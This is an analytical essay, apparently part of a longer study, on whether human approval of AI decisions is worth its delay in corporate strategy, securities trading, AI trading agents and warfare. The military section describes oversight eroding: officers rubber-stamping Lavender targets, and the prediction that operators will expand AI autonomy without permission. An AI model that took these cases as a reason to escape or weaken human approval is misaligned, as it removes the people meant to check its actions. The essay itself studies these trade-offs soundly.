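Suppose an acquisition has an expected profit of $10 million before anyone examines it. The first day of deliberation adds $1 million, by finding better terms or a reason to withdraw, and each later day adds half as much as the day before. The best length of deliberation depends on the danger of losing the deal:

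| Chance of losing the deal each day | Best length of deliberation |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | none |
| 5 per cent | 1 day |
| 1 per cent | 4 days |
| 0.1 per cent | 7 days |

If the daily risk of losing the deal is 10 per cent, the company should sign at once, even though a day's thought would improve the deal by a tenth. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, seven days of thought are worthwhile, but ten are too many because the last three would improve the deal too little to justify the added risk.

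The rule works when each day of waiting adds less than the one before and the daily danger doesn't fall. It fails for the plant because waiting another day brings no information until the year is almost over. A manager who looked only one day ahead would build immediately and give up $17.7 million of expected profit. When information arrives in batches, the company has to compare acting now with waiting for the next batch.

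The rule also distinguishes time spent reviewing a deal from time spent waiting to review it. In the earlier acquisition, the directors waited eight days for a meeting and read for two. The risk of losing the deal was the same each day, but the waiting added nothing to the decision. The company should cut the wait first, and drop the reading only if it adds less than the risk of losing the deal in those two days.

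### Assets that take years to build

Even after a company decides what it wants, building it may take years. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argue that companies can't simply buy some of their most important assets, such as customers' trust, dealers' loyalty or a reputation for quality, and have to accumulate them through consistent behaviour over time. The paper compares such an asset to the water in a bathtub. A company can change the flow from the tap at once, but the level rises gradually, and some water leaks out as knowledge becomes obsolete or customers forget a brand.

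Spending more doesn't fully make up for lost time. Dierickx and Cool call this "time compression diseconomies". A crash research programme that spends the same total budget in half the time typically produces less knowledge than a slower one. Similarly, students in a one-year business degree may learn less than those in a two-year one, even with twice the teaching and study hours per year.

Lost time is harder to recover when building an asset faster raises its total cost. Suppose an asset grows each year by the square root of the amount spent on it that year. A company can build it in four years by spending $25 million a year, or $100 million in total. Building it in two years takes $100 million a year, or $200 million. If the company starts a year late, it must spend about $133 million in total to finish on the original four-year schedule. If it starts a week late because its board took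 that long to approve the programme, it can catch up for about $0.5 million extra.

Dierickx and Cool identify another advantage for early starters, which they call asset mass efficiencies. A company that already has a lot of an asset can often add to it more easily. Satisfied customers recommend a product, and a laboratory with more knowledge is better placed to make the next discovery. If growth is proportional to size, a company that starts a week late stays one week's growth behind. At 20 per cent growth a year, it is about 0.35 per cent smaller than an otherwise identical rival at any moment. If the number of users doubles every week, it is half the rival's size. Waiting a week for approval can therefore leave a company far behind if early growth is fast enough, even when the decision has consequences that last for decades.

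But Dierickx and Cool say that many assets do not behave in these ways, and a rival can also make an old asset useless. Xerox had an extensive service network for its photocopiers. Canon competed by designing machines that needed less service, so Xerox's head start in building the network mattered much less. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) traces the costs of hurrying to the productivity of the building process, the length of its cycles and limits on how much a company can absorb. AI could plausibly raise productivity and shorten cycles in a research laboratory, but its staff and customers might still take as long to absorb the results.

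### Do companies that move first keep their lead?

Deciding fast is different from moving first, because a company can quickly decide to let others go first. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's 1988 survey of research on first movers describes how early entrants can gain by getting ahead in technology, taking scarce resources such as good locations, or winning customers who later find it hard or expensive to switch. But late entrants can copy the pioneer's work, enter after the main uncertainties have been resolved, and exploit new technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla later argued that a first mover is most likely to keep its advantage where the market and its technology both change slowly.

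Their argument complicates the claim that speed matters most in fast-changing industries. Opportunities there disappear sooner, so a company has more reason to hurry, but each lead it wins may also disappear sooner. In a slow industry, a company may have plenty of time to decide, and the first entrant may still benefit for decades.

Shepherd and colleagues add another condition, munificence, which is management researchers' term for how many resources and growth opportunities the business environment offers. They argue that in a growing market a company that decides fast can more easily defend its early gains and has the money to correct its mistakes, while in a hostile market one bad decision may ruin it. They also acknowledge the counterargument that a company that misses a rare opportunity may wait a long time for the next. Using surveys of top managers and other data on strategic decisions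 at 117 British firms, they found that munificence changed how decision speed related to decision quality. This held even in fast-changing markets, where earlier theory had expected speed to help.

### Do companies that decide faster do better?

The best-known study in favour of speed is Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). She and her colleagues interviewed the whole top management team at each of eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing quickly. They asked about one or two major decisions at each firm, such as developing a new product or forming an alliance, and measured the time from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to a commitment to act. Four firms took between six weeks and four months, and the other four took between six and 18 months. Eisenhardt reports averages of 2.8 months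 for the fast firms and 14 for the slow ones.

The fast firms did better. Sales at one, which Eisenhardt calls Zap, grew by 25 to 100 per cent a quarter, and another fast firm tripled its sales in the year after the study. One slow firm went bankrupt within a year because it had missed its market, and sales at another, Presidential, fell by 30 per cent. Managers at the slow firms blamed delay. Presidential had spent 18 months deciding whether to develop a product, and its executives said that its products reached the market too late.

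The fast teams decided sooner while using more information about current operations and competitors, meeting more regularly to discuss it, and considering more options at once. When Zap needed cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while also preparing bank loans and a public share offering. Its preferred partner pulled out, but Zap quickly signed with its second choice, and the whole decision took three months. Presidential, a slow firm, spent nine months on a single option, which collapsed, and then another five months looking for an alternative. The slow teams sometimes made a hasty choice after months of delay. The chief executive of Alpha, another slow firm, finally made a snap decision to develop a product that nobody had seriously analysed.

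These findings suggest that long deliberation is not usually careful. Omicron's top team took a year to decide whether to change strategy and another six months to choose a new one. An executive there told the researchers, "You don't know any more even though you wait." Waiting has value only if the company learns something from it, and the slow firms seem to have learned very little during much of their delay. A company whose board dithers over AI proposals for a year could have the same trouble.

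Eisenhardt's results don't favour autonomous AI over human-approved AI, however. Every firm in the study relied on people to decide, and the fast ones won with meetings, experienced advisers and better information. An AI system could monitor sales and competitors, develop several options at once and test each against the budget, while executives still made the final decision. The results suggest that this would help slow teams a great deal, whether a person or the AI made the final decision. A ten-day approval would account for about 3 per cent of the roughly 11 months that separated the fast firms from the slow ones.

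Eisenhardt calls her evidence on performance "tenuous", since many other things affect it. The sample is also very small, and the causation could run the other way. A healthy firm may decide quickly because it has good options and little internal conflict, while a failing one hesitates because every option is bad. Two of her cases weaken this explanation, because the fast-deciding firms Promise and Triumph were losing money at the time of the study and grew afterwards. But good managers may produce both quick decisions and good results, in which case a mediocre firm would gain little by deciding faster. At Omicron, a new chief executive sped up decisions, and in his first year sales rose by 50 per cent and the firm became profitable. This at least compares the same company before and after, but he made other changes too, and those may explain the improvement.

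Larger studies partly agree with Eisenhardt. Judge and Miller (1991), as Shepherd and colleagues report, found that faster decisions went with better performance in fast-changing environments but not in slow-changing ones. If that is right, the second premise fails for companies as well as in theory. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000, and found that firms that decided faster later had higher growth and profitability. Because the study measured performance after decision speed, reverse causation is less of a problem than in a single survey, though good management could still explain both the speed and the later profits. The study also used hypothetical choices, and executives may decide faster on paper than with the company's money at stake.

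*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) combined 239 results from 127 studies. The average effect on performance was 0.21 for decision speed, 0.22 for implementation speed, and 0.10 for the speed of responding to competitors. If these are correlations, as is usual in such analyses, decision speed accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in performance, and response speed for about 1 per cent. On average, speed went with better performance, but reacting quickly to rivals seems to matter less than carrying out plans quickly. Kolev and colleagues found that all three effects varied with the context and the research methods, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular company.

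Other studies have found that speed does harm. According to Shepherd and colleagues, Forbes reported in 2005 that new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive. A young company often has too little money to recover from a mistake, which fits the argument about hostile markets. In *The speed trap exploring the relationship between decision and temporal context* (2002), Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning followed a firm that, according to Shepherd and colleagues, became caught in a cycle of faster and faster decisions that ended in bankruptcy.

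Hurried decisions could create more urgent decisions. A firm that signs a contract quickly may promise a delivery date it will struggle to meet, rush to hire people to meet it, and then have to fix their mistakes urgently. If every 10 hurried decisions create 12 new urgent ones, the number grows by a fifth each round. A reviewer who stops some of the bad commitments could therefore save time later, even though approval takes time now. An AI system that acted alone and made the same kind of mistake could go through many rounds before anyone noticed. One case isn't enough to tell how common such cycles are, though, and a company that decides quickly using good information may avoid them.

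MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategy as Strategic Decision Making* makes a stronger case for speed in rapidly changing markets. It argues that decisions that change a company's direction come up more often in these markets, so the ability to make them frequently and fast is the basis of good strategy. If AI makes more markets change rapidly, a board may have to approve several major decisions a year instead of one, and the queues described earlier could form at board level too. But the article also calls for high-quality decisions with wide support, and persuading the people who have to carry them out can take time. Shepherd and colleagues likewise warn that skipping this work can provoke conflict within the management team and damage the decision.

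"Fast" in this research means weeks or months. The quickest decision in Eisenhardt's sample took six weeks, long enough for four ten-day board reviews. A company that cuts a decision from 14 months to three may catch a market it would have missed, but cutting it from three months to three seconds wouldn't necessarily bring a similar gain. Once a company decides well before customers, competitors or technology change, deciding even faster helps very little. If AI-run rivals began to change products every week, a three-month decision would be too slow, and a ten-day one might be too.

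## Investing: microsecond races and multi-year holdings

Some firms already trade within millionths of a second, in the same shares that other funds hold for years. Investing therefore allows a direct comparison between a contest decided almost entirely by speed and one that leaves plenty of time to think.

### Racing to reach an old price

The fastest firms practise latency arbitrage, which means trading at an out-of-date price before the firm offering it can withdraw it. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges. On each, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, and earns the difference between its two prices) offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. Heavy buying on one exchange pushes the price there to £10.03. The offer on the other exchange is now out of date, so several fast firms send orders to buy at £10.00 while the market maker sends a message to cancel. The exchange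 handles messages in order of arrival, so if a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains £30 at the market maker's expense.

Everyone in this race sees the same news, so better judgement doesn't help. The exchange would have to put one message ahead of the others even if ten firms had identical equipment. Firms therefore pay for microwave links between cities and for space on the roofs of exchanges to gain a tiny lead.

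Ordinary market data record only the messages that succeed, so they don't show who lost these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used records that the UK's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange, which also include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants acted on the same share, price and side of the market at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

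The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's and won only because of random variation in the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses.

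In latency arbitrage, delay alone is enough to rule out human approval of trades. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so every opportunity would be gone before anyone could approve it. The expense of employing approvers would be a smaller obstacle. The average race was worth about £2, and the 100 shares together had roughly 54,000 races a day, worth about £108,000 in total. At two seconds per race, four traders could review them all during trading hours, and their pay would be a small fraction of that total.

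Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The world's listed companies were worth over $90 trillion in 2020, according to the World Bank, so the races are worth only about 0.005 per cent of that each year. The estimate is rough because it extends nine weeks of London data to the whole world, and it leaves out races in currencies, bonds and futures. The cost is small for an ordinary investor, roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade, but large for pension funds that trade billions.

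### How exchanges could remove the reward

Speed is valuable here partly because of how exchanges process orders. Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed an alternative called frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. If several firms want the market maker's stale £10.00 offer, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.03. The market maker can also cancel at any time before the auction.

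A firm that is *d* seconds faster than its rival then benefits only if news arrives so late in the interval that the firm can respond before the auction and the rival can't. If the interval lasts *B* seconds and news is equally likely at any moment, the chance of this is *d*/*B*. With a lead of 10 microseconds and an auction every tenth of a second, the chance is 1 in 10,000. A trader who needs two seconds to respond would still miss every auction held in that time. If auctions took place hourly, a two-second delay would matter for only about one in 1,800 pieces of news, but investors would have to wait up to an hour to trade.

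Some exchanges use speed bumps, which deliberately delay orders. IEX, a US exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds and uses the time to update the prices of certain orders already on its books. An equal delay on every message would leave the order of arrival unchanged, so a speed bump has to favour somebody. A common design delays orders to buy or sell at a quoted price but lets market makers cancel their quotes at once. The objection is that market makers could advertise attractive prices and withdraw them whenever a real customer tried to trade.

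Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They add that the firms profiting from races have a strong incentive to keep the present rules, and that regulators have not broadly agreed on what to do. The pressure towards autonomous trading therefore depends partly on rules that regulators could change. But neither reform would bring back human approval of individual trades, because both work with delays of a fraction of a second.

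### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Speed also makes mistakes more expensive. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, started using new trading software. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. An obsolete program on that server kept sending orders because it did not register when customers' orders had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. A firm would have to win about 150 million average London races to earn that much. Knight needed an emergency rescue within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

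Knight's staff were present but didn't understand what was happening. The firm's systems had sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Nobody could have approved each trade at that speed, but a standing rule to halt trading after a $10 million loss would have stopped the damage in about a minute. The episode gives little support to the idea that a person watching a screen can control a very fast system.

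### Funds that hold shares for years

Patient investors make money in a completely different way. They look for companies that the market has valued wrongly and wait for the price to correct, which may take years. To study them, researchers use a measure called active share, which compares a fund with its benchmark, the index that it tries to beat:

Active share = ½ Σ |*w*<sub>fund</sub> − *w*<sub>benchmark</sub>|

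Here *w* is the proportion of a portfolio's money in each stock, and the sum covers every stock in either portfolio. If a benchmark is half company A and half company B, a fund with 70 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B has an active share of 20 per cent. A fund that copies its benchmark exactly has an active share of zero.

*Patient capital outperformance* (Cremers and Pareek, 2016) found that, among US share portfolios that differed greatly from their benchmarks (those with high active share), only those that held their shares for over two years beat the market on average, by more than 2 per cent a year. Funds that traded frequently generally did worse than the market, even with high active share. Patient funds that stayed close to their benchmarks also did badly on average. If patient funds with high active share managed $250 billion and earned an extra 2 per cent, they would gain $5 billion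 a year, as much as the estimated prize for all the world's latency races in shares.

Cremers and Pareek suggest that the opportunity exists because few investors commit money to patient strategies. A fund manager who buys an undervalued share may see it fall further for two years, and clients may withdraw their money before the price recovers. An AI system wouldn't become anxious while waiting, but anxious clients might still withdraw their money.

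Other researchers have challenged parts of this picture. In *Deactivating Active Share* (2016), Andrea Frazzini, Jacques Friedman and Lukasz Pomorski of the investment firm AQR found that, among funds with the same benchmark, high active share was as likely to accompany worse performance as better. This does not settle whether patience helps. In *Do Funds Make More When They Trade More?* (2017), Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found that a fund tends to earn more after it has traded more than usual. They compared each fund with its own past, whereas Cremers and Pareek compared different funds, so both results can be true. A manager may usually hold shares for years but trade more when opportunities are unusually good.

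In *Holding Horizon*, Chunhua Lan, Fabio Moneta and Russ Wermers used a different measure of how long funds keep their shares. They found some support for patience, as long-horizon funds picked shares that did better over the following years. But none of these studies assigned managers to hold shares for longer. Good managers may be able to do so because their clients trust them, while struggling funds have to sell when clients leave. Some of the extra return could also be a reward for owning certain types of share, such as cheap or stable ones.

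Holding a share for years is also different from taking a long time to decide to buy it. A manager could buy after ten minutes' thought and keep the share for a decade, or deliberate for a month and sell the next day. What approval delay costs depends on how quickly the opportunity disappears. If half of the remaining gap between a share's price and its true value closes every *H* trading days, a delay of *d* days loses a proportion 1 − 2<sup>−*d*/*H*</sup> of the possible gain:

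| Time for half the gap to close | Gain lost by waiting one trading day |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 per cent |
| 1 week | 13 per cent |
| 1 day | 50 per cent |
| 1 hour | 99 per cent |

A fund whose opportunities last for years can therefore ask a committee to approve every purchase. This won't overload the committee, because a fund that holds 50 stocks for two years each makes only about 25 purchases a year. Waiting for approval might even help if an important announcement is due.

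These figures assume that the gap closes steadily. If most of it closes on the day a company announces its profits, a fund that buys a day late loses most of the gain, however long it planned to hold the share. AI could also make approval more costly by correcting mistaken prices sooner. If many AI investors looked for the same undervalued companies, gaps that now last a year might close in a week, and the cost of a one-day delay would rise from 0.3 to 13 per cent. The added competition would probably shrink the total available gain too.

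### How AI investors have performed

A large language model takes seconds to read the news and reply, so it can't compete in a microsecond race. Researchers instead test whether models can make good daily or weekly decisions. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two published trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on 20 years of past prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) and *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ran simulated portfolios on live prices, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three contrasting periods and let the models see each headline only after its publication.

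| Study | Period and assets | AI systems | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2004–2024; US shares, including companies that later left the market | FinMem and FinAgent | Buying and holding; trading rules; other kinds of machine learning |
| Yu and colleagues | 18 August to 24 October 2025; 15 US shares and 10 prediction markets | 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 | Mainly the other models |
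| Qian and colleagues | 1 August to 30 September 2025; two US shares and two cryptocurrencies | Four agent designs, each run on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Buying and holding |
| Wang | 2020, 2022, and 2 January to 11 November 2026; 56 large US shares | Six small to mid-size models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An S&P 500 index fund; all 56 shares held equally; five trading rules |

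The 20-year test shows how misleading a short trial can be. FinMem's developers reported a gain of 61.8 per cent on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues repeated that short trial, the system gained 19.9 per cent with one version of GPT-4o and 5.3 per cent with another. Over 20 years, on randomly chosen shares from the S&P 500 (an index of large US companies), buying and holding earned 6.7 per cent a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5 per cent and FinMem lost 0.1 per cent. FinAgent beat buying and holding on shares that had recently been rising, by 14.0 to 9.9 per cent a year, but its returns were much lower relative to the risk it took.

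Both systems were too cautious when the market rose strongly and took too much risk when it fell. FinMem also traded so often that its commissions were five to nine times FinAgent's. Faster trading wouldn't have solved either problem. A committee that could approve only a few trades a month would have reduced FinMem's commissions.

Qian and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that AI agents consistently outperformed buying and holding. Buying and holding Tesla gained 46.9 per cent in two months, more than any of the agents, although the best of them gained 40.8 per cent with smaller swings in value. One agent design gained 39.7 per cent on the cryptocurrency Ether, about twice as much as buying and holding, but lost 29.2 per cent on Tesla. Two months of results on four assets are far too little data to tell skill from luck. Wang found that two runs of the same model in the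 same period, differing only in a random starting number, ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart.

In Yu and colleagues' test, all 21 models made money on US shares, gaining 3.6 per cent on average. The main results don't include an index for comparison, so a rising market could explain the gains. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as a recession or a ceasefire, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and the average loss was about 22 per cent.

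Wang provides the most careful test of skill. He separated each portfolio's return into the part that anyone could have earned by holding similar kinds of shares and a remainder called alpha. Formally, he estimated

*r* = *α* + *β*<sub>1</sub>*M* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*S* + *β*<sub>3</sub>*G* + *β*<sub>4</sub>*P* + *ε*,

where *r* is the daily return above the interest on cash. *M*, *S*, *G* and *P* are the returns to holding the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each *β* measures how strongly the portfolio follows one of these, and *ε* is chance variation. A skilled investor should have a positive *α*.

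None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14 per cent a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs was −2.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to 0.1 per cent, so the models as a group almost certainly had no useful skill at picking shares. A simple rule of following price trends earned 19.0 per cent in 2026 and the index fund earned 12.1 per cent, while no model averaged more than 8.1 per cent. The models used only public prices and headlines, and they were not the most powerful ones available, so the result doesn't rule out better AI investors.

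### Late news or poor judgement?

Delay could explain some of the failure. Wang's agents made decisions after the market closed on every fifth trading day, and their orders went through at the next morning's opening price. Companies often announce profits in the evening, so prices can adjust before the market reopens. Wang illustrated the problem with a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned an average of 0.32 per cent per trade when the test wrongly let it trade at the closing price before an evening headline appeared, but lost 0.07 per cent when it had to wait for the first opening after the headline.

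A faster agent would not necessarily have made money. For ten heavily reported companies in 2026, prices moved by an average of 0.40 per cent in the direction of news about profits or forecasts within roughly the first hour. After costs, an agent trading after that hour would have earned a further 0.41 per cent by the next day's close, and one waiting until the next opening would have earned 0.31 per cent. Neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. In a shorter sample of 58 trading days, agents acting within five minutes didn't earn a significant return either. The data are too limited to show how much a minute is worth, and they don't show that removing human approval would have made the agents profitable.

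When Wang removed the headlines, the agents' returns changed by an average of only −0.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies made no clear difference either. The delay in the news may explain why reading it didn't help, but it doesn't explain why the agents' other decisions were poor.

They judged the 2020 stock market crash badly. On average they had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February, and only 14 per cent at its lowest point on 23 March. At the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had 42 per cent. They had plenty of time to buy back in, but waited too long.

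### What a one-day approval would have changed

Yu and colleagues come closest to testing approval delay directly. They recalculated each model's return as if its portfolio on a given day had been the one it chose 1 to 16 days earlier, and compared the result with the original return. On US shares, a two-day delay slightly improved returns, by about 0.03 per cent. On Polymarket, longer delays lowered returns by about 2 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that timely decisions matter, but the reduction is small beside the average Polymarket loss of 22 per cent. The longer delays are also a poor test, because the formula leaves out more days as the delay grows, and a 16-day delay leaves only 18 of the 50 trading days.

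Wang didn't test a one-day delay, but his results suggest it would have made little difference. The shares his agents bought beat the index fund by an average of 0.18 per cent over the next five trading days, and the shares they sold beat it by 0.32 per cent. If those gains came evenly, waiting another day would have cost about 0.04 per cent per purchase and gained about 0.06 per cent per sale. The agents made about 100 trades in each run, or roughly two a week, which one person could easily review.

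A day's delay would have mattered most during the crash. The market fell by about a third in 23 trading days, or nearly 1.8 per cent a day. The agents moved 55 per cent of their money out of shares during that time, so making every sale a day later would have cost them roughly 1 per cent of their portfolios. Staying out during the recovery cost much more. The market rose by about 51 per cent to regain its peak by August, so each tenth of a portfolio kept in cash throughout meant missing a gain of about 5 per cent on the whole portfolio.

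A human approver would have improved the agents' results only by recognising their mistakes, and none of the four studies tested whether people could do that. Many professional investors also sold shares in March 2020 and might have approved the same sales. A person could instead have fixed the balance between shares and cash in advance. Wang's agents followed such instructions reliably. However, holding a fixed amount of cash protected them in 2022 but reduced their gains in the 2020 recovery, so someone still had to judge how much risk to take.

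## War: fast engagements and slow strategy

Armies make some decisions in seconds and others over years, often in the same war. Military writers separate these decisions by level. An engagement is a single fight, such as an air battle or a strike on one building. A campaign is a series of engagements that a commander plans together over weeks or months, for example to destroy an enemy's air force. War aims are what the government wants from the fighting, such as an enemy's withdrawal or a safe route for its own ships. A one-minute human check could lose an engagement but make no difference to war aims that a government takes months to settle.

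### Boyd's loop

The usual argument for speed in war comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. He described a fight as a loop of four steps that each side repeats: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out from training and experience what the turn means, chooses a response and carries it out. Daniels (2021) explains in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that Boyd designed the loop for one-to-one fights between similar aircraft, and thought the pilot who completed it faster could dominate the other.

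The slower pilot is at a disadvantage because the situation is more likely to change before he acts. Suppose an enemy changes course every *m* seconds, and a pilot takes *d* seconds from observing to acting. If he is equally likely to observe at any moment, the chance that his response is out of date is *d*/*m*, up to 100 per cent. Against an enemy who turns every five seconds, the response is out of date 20 per cent of the time for a pilot who needs one second and 80 per cent of the time for one who needs four.

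Waiting for approval lengthens *d*, but how much harm this does depends on *m*. A one-minute check would make every move in this dogfight useless. Against a missile launcher that moves every 30 minutes, the same minute adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of missing it, and against a factory it adds almost nothing.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, applies the argument to all of modern war. In a September 2026 speech covered in MeriTalk's *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*, he said that "advantage will go to the side who can see first" and then understand, decide and act first.

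### Where seconds decide

Missile defence is the clearest case for removing human approval. The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship until it is close. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. Suppose each attempt to shoot it down takes 25 seconds and works 70 per cent of the time. The crew can make three attempts, so the missile gets through 2.7 per cent of the time. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve the first shot, there is time for only two attempts, and the missile gets through 9 per cent of the time.

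Deadlines this short also impair people's judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. A person approving attacks under that pressure adds delay and may not improve the decision much. But an automatic system could make the same mistake, and nobody would have time to notice.

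In the best-known test of AI in air combat, an AI system beat an experienced US fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the contest in 2020. The system received exact information about the pilot's position, which a real aircraft would have to get from its own sensors, so the score exaggerates how well it would have done in the air.

AI has already sped up some warnings to real aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that intelligence about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit and now takes two or three seconds, according to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers between 170 and 250 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026)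 reports that Conley also said the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the 2026 war with Iran. That is a commander's own assessment, but a warning 20 minutes earlier could plausibly decide whether a crew survives. The gain came from passing on information faster, and the crew could still choose how to respond.

Sometimes an operator can't approve an attack because the enemy has jammed the link to the drone. Caine pointed to drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to continue towards a target after losing that link. The operator can still choose the target before launch, but can't call the drone back if civilians appear after the link is lost.

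Cyber defence has slightly longer deadlines, which AI may shorten. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed the patch. If attackers need ten days to do this and a customer needs five days to test and approve the patch, the customer is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same approval process leaves the customer exposed for four days.

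Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to speed up cyber work, including finding flaws and writing attacks and repairs. He argues that attackers gain more from faster tools when bureaucracy is the defenders' slowest step. A defender may need a manager's approval to wipe an infected computer, while a criminal gang has few such rules. Companies can delegate these decisions or approve future versions of a product in advance, but Lohn warns that they may not accept the technical and legal risks of doing so.

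### The Chocolate Factory

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that even if an army keeps people in charge of fast decisions, those people may stop exercising real judgement. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they can't wrap in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

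Hill and Gerras question whether people and machines working together must outperform either alone. They accept, for the sake of argument, that each can do things the other cannot. But they argue that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and more complicated operations will require decisions faster than people can make them. A delay to one decision also makes the next one more out of date. Officers under this pressure can ask for help, but everyone else will be equally busy. Giving up goes against military culture, so officers will improvise.

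The essay describes three ways officers might reduce the delay, each of which makes their approval less meaningful. An officer may bundle many small decisions into one and approve the whole without knowing what is in it. He may accept the AI's recommendations without checking them. Or he may change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions automatically.

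Their main evidence comes from users of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said another 36,000 targets were waiting. Another said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

This is strong evidence of deference, but weaker evidence that machine speed forced it on him. Even 90 targets a day take only half an hour at 20 seconds each. He may have had other duties, but his superiors could have assigned more people. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day could spend ten minutes on each of the 36,000 targets and finish in 30 days. The war lasted much longer than that, so the army had time for longer reviews. It chose to bomb faster, for military or political reasons.

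Hill and Gerras focus mainly on a different kind of war, where an enemy with its own mass of drones sets the pace. Their argument is much stronger there, since an army can't slow down without losing drones, ships or soldiers. They conclude that AI systems will probably inevitably kill without human intervention. They also suggest that an AI built to weigh the risks to people might choose more compassionately than an officer who uses an AI adviser. They cite an experiment in which people judged job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them, though hiring is very different from bombing.

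### What speed adds to a campaign

Campaign planning takes days, so AI can save a lot of time without removing the commander. The US military takes 72 hours to plan each day's air operations. In *Beyond Targeting*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks AI could make this faster and more flexible, with fewer staff and no loss of human judgement. It points to an earlier exercise with the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, in which 20 people did work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

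If a general takes an hour to approve a plan, that hour is about 1.4 per cent of a 72-hour cycle, and it would be about 8 per cent if AI cut the cycle to 12 hours. The general approves hundreds of flights at once, which is a form of the bundling that worries Hill and Gerras, but commanders have always worked this way. According to CSET, the main obstacle to faster planning is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, and removing the general's approval would not improve that access.

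A distant leader who insists on giving approval himself can still badly delay a campaign. On D-Day in June 1944, German generals needed Hitler's permission to move their reserve tanks towards Normandy. Kummer (2025), in *A few thoughts on “Speed versus Quickness”*, writes that the first call about Allied activity came at about 6 am, but that Hitler got the news at about noon and released the tanks that afternoon. Accounts differ on important details. Kummer adds that tanks setting out at noon would have travelled in full daylight, exposed to Allied aircraft, so we can only guess what effect an earlier order would have had. Hitler could have avoided the delay by letting his generals move the tanks on their own authority.

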